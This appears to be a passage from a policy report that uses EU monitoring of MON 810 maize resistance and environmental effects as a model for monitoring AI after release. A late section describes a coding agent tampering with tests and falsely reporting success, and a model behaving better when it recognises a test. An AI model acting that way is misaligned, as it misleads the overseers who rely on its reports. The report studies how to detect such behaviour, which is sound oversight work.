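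Existing surveys would meet only some of the monitoring needs. The reviewers compared Germany's national wildlife programmes with what each case required and found that they could detect stray apple trees or escaped fish. None covered fish diseases, resistance in the microbes that attack fruit trees, or the intensification of fish farming. Official statistics on health or employment probably have similar gaps for AI, because they were not designed to record whether a model was involved.

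The reviewers consider it crucial to record the state of lakes and rivers before any release of the algae. Natural algal communities change so much that a later survey could not easily separate the effects of an escape from ordinary variation. The same reasoning favours doing more before a developer publishes a model's weights. Tse and colleagues would set stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, with limited access first, so that the developer can observe unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

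### Drugs, devices and the problem of approval

Most proposals for AI monitoring borrow from industries other than agriculture, most often from drug safety. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to databases run by regulators, who search the reports for patterns. Ansari recommends this approach because it follows the product as people actually use it and can pick out a few severe cases among many minor ones. Since the regulator runs the database, a company cannot keep the reports to itself. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a field of expertise in drug safety. But the system depends on somebody suspecting the drug. Patients usually know which drugs they took, whereas a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI model read the application.

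Public-health surveillance could add a way to set priorities. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classifies each type of AI harm by phase, from rare emergence through rapid expansion to an endemic state. Regulators can then tighten supervision when a harm enters a new phase. This method also needs better data on exposure.

Medical devices offer a precedent for products that companies keep developing after sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review, finds that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the devices in the FDA's highest risk class. The FDA can inspect manufacturers' data and requires them to prove safety before sale and report failures afterwards. The institute sees a serious limitation in this precedent, because each device has a narrow purpose and the FDA largely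 judges safety for that purpose. An AI regulator would therefore need new ways of exploring risks and probably more monitoring after release.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they cannot sell without approval, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. Companies that develop modified crops also need approval, which gives them the same strong reason to cooperate.

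Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that approval would suit frontier AI in any simple form. By approval they mean that a product must pass set experiments before the government licenses it. They see a weak fit in four areas, and the experience with crops helps with only some of them:

- It is hard to define the product. A crop approval covers a particular genetic modification, but an AI regulator would have to decide whether an update, or a new set of tools, makes a new product.
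- The harms are deeply uncertain, so nobody can give them meaningful probabilities. Crop regulators face this too, and general surveillance is their response.
- The risks may spread from one person or place to another. Drugs mostly affect the patient, while pollen and resistant insects cross the boundaries of a farm, so crops are the better precedent here.
- Many organisations share the work of building and running an AI system. The crop regime makes one authorisation holder responsible, which would work for a hosted model but not for an open one that strangers have modified.

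Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting and by learning from other AI rules as testing improves. Their objections apply less to monitoring, which regulators can require without an approval system. Without one, however, regulators would need some other penalty for companies that neglect monitoring.

Gene technology law offers a possible way around the problem of definition. Australia and the EU regulate the process of genetic modification, so oversight starts in the laboratory, before there is a finished product to define. The AI Act mostly regulates products being brought to market. Yusoff prefers the Australian approach for AI in health care, where several parties may handle a harmful system before a patient encounters it. If applied to all AI research, this approach would cover a great deal of harmless work. Australian law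 exempts listed low-risk activities, but such a list would be difficult to write for AI while experts still disagree about which research is dangerous.

### Pathogens, aircraft and banks

The US programme for dangerous pathogens also covers research. Laboratories must register before they handle any organism or toxin on an official list, and inspectors visit them, often unannounced. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that by 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, when about 300 organisations were registered. The paper takes this as a sign that licensing prevents risky behaviour. It shows that the regulator is willing to act, but the paper's judgement of the programme's overall effect relies partly on interviews with three former officials. The programme's main weakness is that its list leaves out pathogens that someone could engineer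 but has not yet made. Canada also keeps a list, but requires laboratories to assess the risks of new organisms as well. An AI regulator that tracked only known dangerous capabilities would miss new ones, as the US list does.

Aviation has the best arrangements for learning from an accident. Investigators work separately from both the airlines and the regulator, and people can report problems without the report focusing on blame. Ansari argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. AI has no such investigation system and could use one for incidents such as a cyberattack by an AI agent. Aviation is a poorer guide to slow harms because they involve no single event to investigate.

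Financial regulators have the most experience with monitoring many small transactions. Banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and regulators adjust the reporting thresholds as criminals adapt. More than 200 jurisdictions have developed these rules over about thirty years. Cloud companies could play the banks' role for AI, since they already identify customers and meter their use. But Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting. Banks also look mainly for patterns that resemble known crimes.

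None of these models fits AI closely. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on experts from eight fields, reaches the same conclusion. It describes genome editing and nanoscience as useful comparisons for general-purpose technology because the risks of both become clear only in a particular application. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in rules that focus more on applications than on AI models. Still, the point agrees with what crop regulators found when they moved from one plant and region to another.

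The crop regime's main contribution is a separate legal duty to look for harms that nobody predicted. Drug reporting also reveals unexpected side effects, because doctors can report anything they find suspicious, but the crop rules require the company to plan a search before it sells the product. An AI law could impose the same duty on the developer of every frontier model.

European regulators have enforced this duty weakly. Dolezel and colleagues found that nobody had used existing environmental surveys to monitor MON 810, although the rules allow it. They also found that monitoring focused on resistance in the target pests and did not address wider environmental effects in or around the maize fields. An AI law that copied only the general wording could produce the same result, so lawmakers would need to specify which data the developer must search and how often.

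## Monitoring for the harms that were predicted

The EU's most developed case-specific monitoring concerns one predicted harm, that corn borers will evolve resistance to the toxin in MON 810 maize. Farmers notice resistance only when caterpillars damage plants that should have killed them, and by then the resistance gene is common. Monitoring has to find the gene while it is still rare, which is difficult even for a company that knows exactly what to look for.

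### Turning a prediction into measurements

Researchers can't directly measure the prediction that insects may become resistant, but they can test most of the assumptions behind the company's plan for delaying resistance. One assumption is that resistance genes are rare to begin with. Every corn borer has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the different versions of a gene are called alleles. The resistance allele frequency is the share of all the copies in a population that are the resistant version. According to *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Álvarez, Devos and colleagues, 2018), the plan assumes this frequency is below 1 in 1,000. The plan also assumes that MON 810 makes enough toxin to kill insects with one resistant copy, and that enough farmers plant refuges.

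The refuge assumption is the easiest to check. The industry's rules require a refuge at least 20% as large as the grower's Bt maize and within 750 metres of it (Álvarez, Camargo and Devos, 2019, *Assessment of the 2017 post-market environmental monitoring report*). In a survey of 250 Spanish growers in 2024, 196 had planted a refuge, 46 were exempt because they grew less than 5 hectares, and eight had broken the rule. Messéan and colleagues put compliance among growers above the 5-hectare threshold at 96.8%, but the survey results match that figure only if the exempt growers are counted as compliant. Without them, compliance is 96.1%. The difference is small, but it would grow if more growers were exempt.

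The growers also report their own compliance. Until 2012 a Spanish foundation that supports agricultural technology ran a separate survey, and EFSA's GMO Panel (2016) compared the two in *Annual post-market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report*. For 2009 the company's survey found 91% compliance and the foundation's found 81%. For 2012 the figures were 84% and 93%. A compliance figure from one survey of this size could easily be off by several percentage points.

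### Why a high dose makes resistance recessive

The high dose makes resistance recessive because it kills caterpillars with one copy of the resistance allele, so only those with two copies can survive. At a lower dose, some caterpillars with one copy would survive and pass the allele on.

The difference matters because almost all copies of a rare allele are in insects that carry only one copy. If insects mate at random and the resistance allele has frequency *q*, a share *q*² of them have two copies and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. When *q* is 1%, one insect in 10,000 has two copies and 198 have one. A low dose would let many of those 198 breed, so the allele would spread quickly. A high dose kills them, so only the insect with two copies survives.

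The refuge supplies susceptible moths for that survivor to mate with. This slows the spread of resistance but does not stop it, since some resistant moths will still mate with each other.

The high-dose assumption may hold less well in the field than in the laboratory. Researchers usually feed the caterpillars MON 810 leaves, but corn borers tunnel into the stalks, which contain less toxin. For this reason, Messéan and colleagues want tests of suspected resistance to use whole plants. If the dose in the stalk lets insects with one copy of a resistance gene survive, the refuge will delay resistance for much less time than the models predict.

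### From the maize field to the test dish

The first decision is where to look. The company planned to sample each region every two years, and in 2014 it collected no insects from north-eastern Spain, where resistance was most likely to evolve because MON 810 made up well over half of the maize. The company sampled central and south-western areas instead and found no decrease in susceptibility. The GMO Panel observed that this confirmed only that resistance is unlikely where farmers grow little Bt maize. The company revised its plan and has sampled the north-east every year since 2016.

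In the 2024 tests of the Mediterranean corn borer, for example, collectors searched 36 sites in refuges and other conventional maize at the end of the season. They found too few caterpillars at 24 sites and took 1,732 from the other 12. The laboratory raised these caterpillars, and 1,115 reached adulthood. It put the moths in cages to mate, then tested the offspring of 1,036 of them.

Staff placed 3,324 newly hatched larvae on artificial food coated with purified Cry1Ab, the toxin that MON 810 makes. After seven days they counted the larvae that had failed to moult to the next stage. This "diagnostic dose" should stop more than 99% of susceptible larvae from moulting. It stopped 95.4% on average, and fewer than 99% in each of the three sampling zones. For the European corn borer, the average was 99.5%.

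The laboratory then took the 138 Mediterranean corn borer larvae that had moulted and kept them on MON 810 leaves for ten days. Two moulted again. Both came from the same cage of insects from Girona, where other evidence also suggests that resistance may be evolving. Staff bred the siblings of these two larvae to find out whether the trait was inherited, but a parasite killed the colony before they could finish.

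The result depends heavily on the diagnostic dose. If the dose is too low, ordinary larvae survive and raise false alarms, and if it is too high, it can kill partly resistant larvae and hide a real change. Álvarez and colleagues say that researchers should ideally set the dose using insects collected before farmers grow the crop widely, then validate it on several wild populations. The company did this only in part. Its first dose for the Mediterranean corn borer stopped 96% or 97% of larvae in three of four trials. It then calculated a higher dose from insects collected in north-eastern Spain between 2009 and 2015, after years of exposure to Bt maize. If those insects had already become less susceptible, the new dose would be too high. Even so, it stopped fewer than 99% of Mediterranean corn borer larvae in 2024.

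EFSA and the company also disagree about what to compare the results with. The company uses both the 99% standard and a laboratory strain. In the 2023 season, the results for wild insects were significantly below 99% but not significantly below those for the laboratory strain, so the company concluded that they did not indicate resistance. Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, reject that reasoning because the strain was a poor baseline: the company had replaced it several times because of infections and unexplained differences in susceptibility. EFSA accepts the strain as a check that the test is working, but not as a reason to dismiss a low result.

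The company's statistical test is also weak because it treats the three zones as three data points. In 2016 the laboratory tested 3,230 Mediterranean corn borer larvae, and all three zones fell below 99%, but the test showed no significant difference. EFSA wants the company to compare each zone separately with 99%, since resistance may start in one district.

### What the detection limit means

The detection limit of these tests depends mainly on how many wild insects contributed offspring. Testing more larvae from the same parents adds little information, because they share the same few copies of the gene. In 2024 the laboratory raised only 166 European corn borer adults, and EFSA gives the detection limit as an allele frequency of 7.8%. For the 1,036 Mediterranean corn borer adults it gives 3.1%. Both figures fit a simple formula, where *N* is the number of adults:

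*q* = 1/√*N*

The formula also reproduces the 2023 season's limits of 7.81% for 164 adults and 3.3% for 925. If a recessive resistance allele has frequency *q*, a share *q*² of insects have two copies, so a sample of *N* insects should contain *Nq*² of them on average. The detection limit is the value of *q* at which that average equals one.

EFSA's target is a limit of 3%, which requires about 1,111 adults. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adults, so halving it to 1.5% would require four times as many, or about 4,444. Collectors found only 458 European corn borer caterpillars in 2024, and 36% of them survived to adulthood. At that survival rate, the laboratory would have needed about 3,070 caterpillars to get 1,111 adults.

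The company has not met the target for the European corn borer since these assays began in 2016, and its tests have become less sensitive. It had 554 adults in 2016, which gives a limit of 4.2% by the same formula. According to EFSA's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, the tests of the Mediterranean corn borer may have met the target for the first time in 2021. They narrowly missed it in 2024.

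Even a test that meets the target would often miss resistance at that level. If a sample should contain one insect with two resistant copies on average, there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. A 95% chance of at least one requires an average of about three, which means sampling some 3,300 adults at a frequency of 3%. The published limit for the Mediterranean corn borer also pools all three zones. If a third of the adults came from each zone, the limit for any one zone was about 5.4%. Messéan and colleagues add that the figure for the European corn borer probably overstates the test's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the caged moths bred.

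The 3% target is meant to leave enough time to respond. The GMO Panel used a computer model to estimate how many generations would pass before half of all copies of the gene were resistant, the point at which it considers a population resistant. Where MON 810 makes up 60% of the maize, this takes at least 13 generations from a frequency of 1%, seven from 3% and five from 5%. The European corn borer has two generations a year in the Ebro valley, so detection at 3% leaves about three and a half years. The panel considered 5% too late and would have preferred 1%, but ruling out a frequency of 1% or more requires a sample of about 10,000 larvae.

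Reporting takes up part of that time. The corn borers went through about three more generations between the end of the 2024 season and EFSA's assessment of that season.

### Finding single copies with an F2 screen

A diagnostic assay can detect a resistance allele only in an insect with two copies, so it misses nearly all the resistance alleles in the population. An F2 screen breeds the insects for one more generation, so that single copies can pair up. Álvarez and colleagues describe four steps:

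1. Researchers keep the offspring of each wild female as a separate family line.
2. They let the brothers and sisters in each line mate with each other.
3. They expose the next generation, called F2, to the toxin or to Bt maize leaves.
4. They count the lines with survivors and calculate back to the allele frequency in the wild.

Suppose one of the founding pair's four copies of the gene is resistant. Half of the pair's offspring inherit it, but none has two resistant copies. When these offspring mate at random, one in 16 of the F2 larvae has two. Testing about 50 larvae from that line then gives a 95% chance of including at least one resistant insect.

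Researchers therefore test four copies of the gene in each line. With 137 lines, they test 548 copies and can expect to find one resistant copy if the frequency of resistance is about 0.18%. A diagnostic assay would require about 300,000 moths to reach the same detection limit.

Camargo and colleagues ran an F2 screen on Mediterranean corn borers from the Ebro valley in 2016. They collected 1,327 caterpillars and started 385 lines, of which 137 produced enough offspring to test. In one line, larvae grew on MON 810 leaves and damaged them in two successive generations. The researchers estimated the resistance allele frequency at 0.36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 1%. The company's diagnostic assay found no loss of susceptibility that season, but with 911 moths its detection limit was 3.3%, about nine times the frequency estimated from the screen.

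The estimate was more than three times the frequency that the refuge strategy assumes, although the interval includes lower values. The researchers used the estimate in a model that predicted resistance would appear in the field after 31 years. That prediction also depends on the rest of the model, including how many farmers plant refuges.

F2 screens are laborious, and the 2016 team lost almost two-thirds of its lines. When EFSA reviewed the method in 2018, only Australia used it routinely, for Bt cotton. But the diagnostic assay is no longer an easy alternative, because corn borers have become so hard to find. The company has agreed to replace the yearly assays for the Mediterranean corn borer with F2 screens from 2025. EFSA wants at least 100 lines in each screen and new model runs with each result. It also wants a screen of the European corn borer in north-eastern Spain, where nobody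 has estimated how common the resistance allele is.

### Which assumptions to test

Companies monitor only the risks that the assessment judged real, which for MON 810 means resistance. Critics consider this too narrow. Annex VII of the 2001 Directive says that monitoring should confirm that "any assumption" about potential harms is correct. Slides from an EFSA meeting in February 2006 highlighted this wording and defined an assumption as something taken for granted. A rating of "negligible" rests on assumptions too, and if one of them is wrong, nobody is measuring the result. In a 2013 paper, European environment agencies therefore called for companies to also test the assumptions behind negligible ratings.

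The guidance notes permit the companies' narrower approach, which also has a practical justification. A risk assessment contains many assumptions, and testing them all would take money and expertise, which the resistance monitoring is already short of. Still, two disputes over MON 810 show what narrow monitoring can miss.

One predicted harm is to butterflies. Maize pollen lands on nearby wild plants, and caterpillars of harmless species may eat it along with the leaves. According to EFSA's models, the toxin in the pollen could endanger species with very high or extreme sensitivity to it. Nobody has identified such a species, and Messéan and colleagues call the risk largely hypothetical, but they also say data are scarce, particularly for species that are not pests. EFSA recommends a 20-metre gap between MON 810 maize and protected habitats where susceptible species may live. In its 2024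 report, the company did not say whether growers keep that distance. Spanish authorities consider the measure unworkable for now, partly because they do not know where the sensitive species live.

The other dispute concerns teosinte, a wild relative of maize that grows as a weed in some Spanish maize fields. If it crossed with MON 810, the hybrids could inherit the toxin gene and perhaps spread more easily. EFSA considers the risk negligible because harm would require an unlikely series of events. The company regards teosinte as irrelevant to the risk assessment and does not include it as a search term in its yearly literature review. Spanish surveys have found no crosses with MON 810 in the field, although research confirms that genes can pass between the two plants. In 2025 Spanish and French researchers began a project to measure how often the plants cross and how well the hybrids survive.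 The project tests the assumptions behind the negligible rating, as the environment agencies wanted, but it is not part of the company's monitoring plan.

A reasonable compromise would be to test an assumption when little evidence supports it and the rating would change if it were false. Assumptions about the sensitivity of protected butterflies meet both conditions. The assumption that a weedkiller-tolerant soybean makes no insect toxin meets neither, because the soybean's developer knows which genes it added.

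The same rule would help with AI. A developer may rate a risk as low because its model failed a dangerous task in testing. The developer is then assuming that the testers got the best performance out of the model, but users may later do better with new tools or more attempts. The developer should therefore repeat the test after release as tools improve, even if it concluded that the risk needs no monitoring.

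### Writing a measurable safety claim for AI

When AI developers release a new model, they describe their safety tests in a document called a system card. Suppose the card for a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, states that the agent "rarely" tampers with the tests that check its work. Tampering could mean deleting a test that the code fails, or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. "Rarely" is too vague to confirm or refute, so the developer must first choose a number, such as one case in 10,000 tasks.

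| | Resistance to MON 810 | Tampering by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Resistance alleles are rare | The agent tampers with tests in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Indicator | Share of larvae that fail to moult at the diagnostic dose | Share of tasks in which the agent weakens or evades a test without permission and reports success |
| Population | Corn borers in north-eastern Spain, each zone separately | Coding tasks that the agent does unattended, each model version separately |
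| Detection limit | 3% allele frequency, or about 1,111 adults | 1 in 10,000 tasks, or about 30,000 tasks with no case found |
| Trigger | Fewer than 99% of larvae fail to moult | Seven or more confirmed cases in 30,000 tasks |

The population should include the places where failure is most likely. Short tasks under close supervision would provide as little evidence about tampering as insects from south-western Spain provided about resistance in the north-east. Each version also needs its own count.

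By a standard statistical rule, reviewers who find no cases in *n* independent tasks can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A detection limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tasks. A popular service could supply that many within a day, whereas the corn borer laboratories have to wait for the next season.

Recognising a case is harder than finding enough tasks. An agent may have a good reason to change a test, and reviewers may miss a well-hidden change. The developer can measure what share of cases reviewers catch by planting known ones among the tasks. If they catch 80%, the developer needs 37,500 tasks for the same limit. Planted cases serve the same purpose as control groups in a laboratory assay, which researchers sometimes neglect. In one of the two zones tested in 2024, the laboratory tested 799 of 838 European corn borer larvae without controls,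 and EFSA said this severely limited what anyone could conclude.

Tasks from the same customer also resemble each other, like larvae from the same parents. If ten customers supplied all 30,000 tasks, the sample would contain much less information than 30,000 unrelated tasks would. The developer should report the number of customers as well as the number of tasks, just as EFSA bases its limit on the number of parent moths.

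The trigger for an investigation has to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain three cases on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. If the true rate were four times higher, the sample would contain seven or more about 95% of the time. Seven cases is therefore a sensible trigger. Between one and six cases would neither confirm the claim nor clearly refute it, so the developer should enlarge the sample. For a far more serious failure, such as working help with a biological weapon, one confirmed case should be enough.

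The developer should set the number before seeing the data. Otherwise it can explain away a bad result by choosing a more favourable comparison, much as the maize company did with its laboratory strain.

### Provoking a rare failure

Some failures are so rare in ordinary use that even a very large sample will miss them. They may require two uncommon conditions at once, just as resistance requires two copies of an allele. Suppose the coding agent tampers with tests only when it cannot finish the task honestly and has permission to edit the tests. If each condition holds in one task in 100, independently of the other, both hold in one in 10,000. If the agent then tampers 1% of the time, ordinary use will produce about one case per million tasks. The developer would have to review about three million tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

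A tester can instead create both conditions in every task. About 300 such tasks would give the same 95% chance. An F2 screen is more efficient for the same reason, because researchers breed the insects to bring two copies of a rare allele together instead of waiting for this to happen in the wild.

The provoked test would also show that the rate depends on how hard the tasks are, which the original claim omits. One case per million tasks is well within the promised 1 in 10,000. But if customers gave the agent harder tasks, the conditions would coincide more often and the number of cases would rise without any change to the model.

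This method works best for a harm that somebody has already predicted, because the tester has to guess which conditions matter. It also gives a rate under artificial conditions, and the developer can't convert that to a rate for ordinary use without knowing how often customers create those conditions.

Unlike corn borers, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. To guard against this, developers can take real tasks, with the customers' permission, and change a single detail, such as removing a file that the agent needs for an honest solution. They can also place test tasks in the live service, where the tasks look like any other work. Messéan and colleagues similarly recommend sentinel plots for maize, which are small plantings that inspectors check for pests and damage. In Canada, results from such plots have agreed with laboratory tests of the same pest. If an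 agent tampers less in obvious tests than in disguised ones, the developer should rely on the disguised ones and treat the difference as a finding.

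## Monitoring for harms that nobody predicted

General surveillance relies on people who might notice something odd, because a company cannot design a laboratory test for a harm that nobody has thought of. For MON 810 maize, these people are farmers who answer a questionnaire, farmers who complain and scientists who publish. EU guidance suggests also using existing networks that count birds, butterflies and other wildlife, but MON 810's producer does not use their data. In about twenty years, general surveillance has found no unexpected harm from MON 810. This is reassuring only to the extent that these tools could have detected such harm.

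### Farmer questionnaires

Each year, interviewers question about 250 farmers who grow MON 810. Until the company revised it in 2022, the questionnaire covered 25 characteristics, from spraying and yield to the number of birds and mammals in the field. For each one, farmers compared MON 810 with conventional maize and answered "as usual" or "different". If they answered "different", they usually also said in which direction.

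*Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring* (Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company interprets these answers. Some farmers will answer "different" out of uncertainty, so the analysts allow for some stray answers. If significantly more than 90% of farmers say "as usual", the analysts conclude that there is no effect. If not, they check whether more than 10% reported a change in the same direction.

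The company wanted enough fields to tell a true rate of 13% "different" answers from the 10% threshold, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the change. The standard formula for the number of fields, *n*, is:

*n* = [2.326 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the threshold of 10%, *p*₁ is the 13% to be detected, and 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 1% error rate. The formula gives about 2,434 fields. The company calculated 2,436, rounded this up to 2,500, and spread the interviews over ten years, at 250 a year.

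A single year's survey is far less sensitive. With 250 fields, the same formula gives a *p*₁ of about 20%, so the share of farmers noticing a change would have to double before one year's results could reliably show it. Even with the looser error rates common in science (5% for false alarms and 20% for misses), the share would have to reach about 15%. The survey takes ten years to reach full sensitivity, so a company would have to apply to renew a normal ten-year authorisation before the sample was complete.

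The 10% threshold also hides rare harms, however many farmers take part. Suppose MON 810 harmed birds on one farm in 50, and every affected farmer noticed and reported it. A survey of 250 farms would have about a 99% chance of including at least one affected farm. But 98% of answers would still be "as usual", which the analysts would count as no effect. Over ten years, about 50 farmers could report harm to birds without changing that conclusion, and a larger sample would only make the analysts more confident in it. The company could avoid this by keeping the statistical test for common changes and separately investigating every report of serious harm.

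Over the first ten years, interviewers completed 2,627 questionnaires in eight countries, and Bertho and colleagues found no unexpected harm. Ten characteristics passed the 10% threshold, mostly in the farmers' favour. For example, farmers reported higher yields on 54% of the fields and fewer fallen plants on 34%. They reported no significant difference in the numbers of birds, mammals or insects other than the target pests. Bertho and colleagues worked for Monsanto, which sold the maize, and for BioMath, a German company.

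Some of the differences may not be caused by the inserted gene. Bertho and colleagues attribute the more vigorous germination of MON 810 to the good breeding stock and premium seed treatments that came with it. Better seed could also hide a harm caused by the gene.

EFSA did not accept the pooled analysis. In *Assessment of the 2018 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, Álvarez, Georgiadis and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce several of the results. They judged the statistical model inappropriate because it treated yes-or-no answers as continuous measurements. They also thought the margins of error looked too small, and a simple calculation supports this. The paper gives the share of fields with reduced insect control as 20.04%, with a 99% confidence interval from 20.03% to 20.06%. For 2,627 independent answers, the interval should extend about two percentage points either side,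 more than 100 times as wide as the one reported. With a realistic interval, the 10.83% of fields with more vigorous germination would no longer be clearly above the threshold.

The answers were also not all independent, because only 1,262 farmers took part and 52% of the questionnaires came from repeat interviews. Bertho and colleagues tested for an effect of this repetition and found it negligible, but they used the model that EFSA rejected.

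Álvarez and colleagues also questioned how the company chose the farmers. Interviewers found farmers partly through seed companies' customer lists and earlier surveys, so nobody could show that the sample was representative. The interviews about the 2018 season took place in February and March 2019, months after the harvest, when farmers might have forgotten what they saw.

The 2022 revision fixed the timing by starting interviews early in the season, so that farmers know what to look out for. But the company also dropped the questions about wildlife and the surrounding environment, according to *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2024). Farmers can still mention unusual observations, but interviewers no longer ask specifically about birds.

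Fewer farmers now agree to take part in the survey. Bertho and colleagues put the response rate for the first ten years at about 98%. In Spain it was 49.7% for the 2018 season, 48.4% for 2022 and 38.3% for 2024. The company may have calculated the earlier figure differently, but a survey that most farmers decline can easily miss those with something to report. The 250 farmers who answered for 2024 grew 6.1% of Spain's MON 810. The company interviewed nobody in Portugal and relied on official inspections of ten farms there.

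### Complaint systems

Farmers who see something wrong with MON 810 can report it without waiting to be interviewed. Each bag of seed comes with a guide that lists contact details for the seed company and the seed association. The company checks the complaint and, if it concerns the product, inspects the field and tests larvae for resistance. Since 2016, the Spanish plant breeders' association, ANOVE, has compiled the complaints received by companies that sell MON 810.

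A complaint system has advantages over a questionnaire because every farmer can complain, at any time in the season, and a single complaint can start an inspection. In 2016 the companies received 1,556 complaints, six of them about how well MON 810 worked. According to Bertho and colleagues, follow-up checks linked none of the six to resistance.

By 2024 the number of complaints had fallen to 436, about 65% below the 2018 total. The company attributed none of the 436 to the Bt trait, and Messéan and colleagues report that most concerned general matters such as seed quality or yield. The area of MON 810 in Spain shrank by about 40% over the same period, so complaints fell faster than the planted area. The seed may have improved, or farmers may have stopped bothering to complain. To find out, someone would need to know how many farmers are aware of the complaint system and how many of those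 with a problem use it.

The instructions to farmers are also vague. Farmers are supposed to report damage "higher than expected", but the company has not told them how much damage to expect. In 2024 EFSA recommended setting a clear threshold and giving farmers some incentive to report.

Farmers' limited training is another weakness. In the 2024 survey, 86% of the farmers who reported high corn borer pressure could not tell the European corn borer from the Mediterranean one. Farmers who cannot distinguish these two pests are unlikely to notice if a harmless moth disappears from the edge of the field.

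Even a well-trained farmer has little reason to tell a seed company about a decline in wild insects, because people complain about what costs them money and the decline may cost the farmer nothing. A complaint system is therefore much better at finding faults in the product than at finding harm to anyone or anything other than the customer.

### Existing environmental networks

Existing networks could fill that gap, because many count wildlife whether or not it matters to farmers. Volunteers and government agencies across Europe have monitored birds, butterflies, soil and water, in some cases for decades. In principle, a company could compare trends in areas with and without its crop.

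In *The use of existing environmental networks for the post-market monitoring*, Smets, Alcalde and colleagues (2014) listed 205 environmental networks, examined 144 and found none suitable as a main monitoring tool. Most of the researchers worked for companies that sell GM crops, and the industry association EuropaBio paid for the study. They relied on public information and did not ask any network for its raw data, so they may have underestimated what the networks could offer.

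Still, several of their objections are sound. Of 59 networks that published annual reports, only nine did so in the year of the observations, and 20 took two years or more. None of the nature conservation networks recorded farming practices, and none of the 144 networks listed GM crops as a possible cause of a change. One Dutch wildlife network could detect a shift of about 5% in population levels in a given year, but a soil network could detect only changes of about 20%.

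Smets and colleagues also argue that tests before approval would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for a network to detect. This is unconvincing because those tests are small and short, while a long-running survey would be most useful for effects that need years of widespread planting to develop.

According to Smets and colleagues, a 2006 review of German monitoring networks found that their data were generally good, but that they might not sample when and where farmers grew GM crops. In 2008, the last season in which German farmers grew MON 810, they planted only 3,173 hectares, well under 1% of the country's maize, so few survey sites can have been near it. A network designed to follow national trends could not have detected a local effect around so few fields, and a steady national trend would not have been evidence about the effects of MON 810.

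Farmers in Spain grow far more MON 810, but the networks there have similar problems. In 2025 the Spanish authorities assessed networks that collect pollinator data in the north-east and found none currently suitable. The networks had no data on maize cultivation, their maps were too coarse, and they could not link a change in pollinators to MON 810. The authorities concluded that a network would have to be designed for the purpose, and they are studying whether some existing ones could be adapted.

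Part of the missing information already exists. Messéan and colleagues mention, when discussing refuges, that the Spanish agency that manages farm subsidies records the exact location of every MON 810 plot each year. If the authorities shared those locations, pollinator surveyors could at least compare sites near MON 810 with sites far from it, provided enough survey sites were close to the fields.

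The company also objects that the networks cannot prove what caused a change. EFSA replies that they don't have to, since an unusual decline where farmers grow MON 810 would be reason enough to investigate. EFSA's view fits the purpose of general surveillance better. Farmers' answers and complaints cannot establish a cause either, so requiring that would rule out every tool.

### Literature searches

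Once a year the company searches scientific databases for new studies of MON 810 and its toxin. For the 2024 season it found 455 publications and judged five relevant, two of which it had found the year before. It concluded that none of the five changed the risk assessment. EFSA agreed, but wanted better reasons for excluding some of the others.

A literature search can cover effects that no farmer would see, such as harm to stream insects. It can also draw on research from countries that grow far more GM crops than Europe does. But it finds only what researchers have chosen to study and managed to publish, often years after the event.

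The screening also depends on the company's judgement. For the 2022 season, the company found 407 publications. It excluded 393 after a quick check and eight after a closer one, and kept five. It could not classify the remaining publication because the paper did not make clear which maize the researchers had used, and the company did not write to them to ask.

In the first ten years, the company also examined unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. According to Bertho and colleagues, reviewers took a study that found no harm as confirmation of the original risk assessment and did nothing further. If a study suggested harm, experts examined its methods for weaknesses. Checking alarming studies carefully is sensible, but a badly designed study can also miss a real effect. By checking the quality of only the studies that suggested harm, the company made the evidence more likely to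 appear to support its product.

### A new weed in Spain

Teosinte, a weedy relative of maize, shows how these tools work in practice. It comes from Mexico and Central America and can produce more than three times as much seed as maize. Most of the seed falls before or during the harvest, and some survives in the soil for years. *Teosinte in Europe* (Trtikova, Lohn and colleagues, 2017) describes serious damage to maize in northern Spain, where farmers grow most of the EU's MON 810.

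Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, has grown in France since 1990. *Update of environmental risk assessment conclusions and risk management recommendations of EFSA* (Devos, Aiassa and colleagues, 2022) dates the first formal reports from Spain to 2014. A European Parliament resolution (2016) and Testbiotech's *Appearance of teosinte in Spain and cultivation of genetically engineered maize MON810* (2016) both date its arrival there to 2009. Maize has no native wild relatives in Europe, so teosinte introduced a wild plant to which the toxin gene in MON810 could have spread.

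Testbiotech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, raised the matter with the European Commission in February 2016, together with other outside campaign groups. Testbiotech's *Open NGO Letter to Commission on Teosinte in Spain* (2016) called for an investigation and an end to MON 810 cultivation in Spain. It also asked the Commission to withdraw the authorisation, on the grounds that Monsanto had repeatedly failed to monitor properly.

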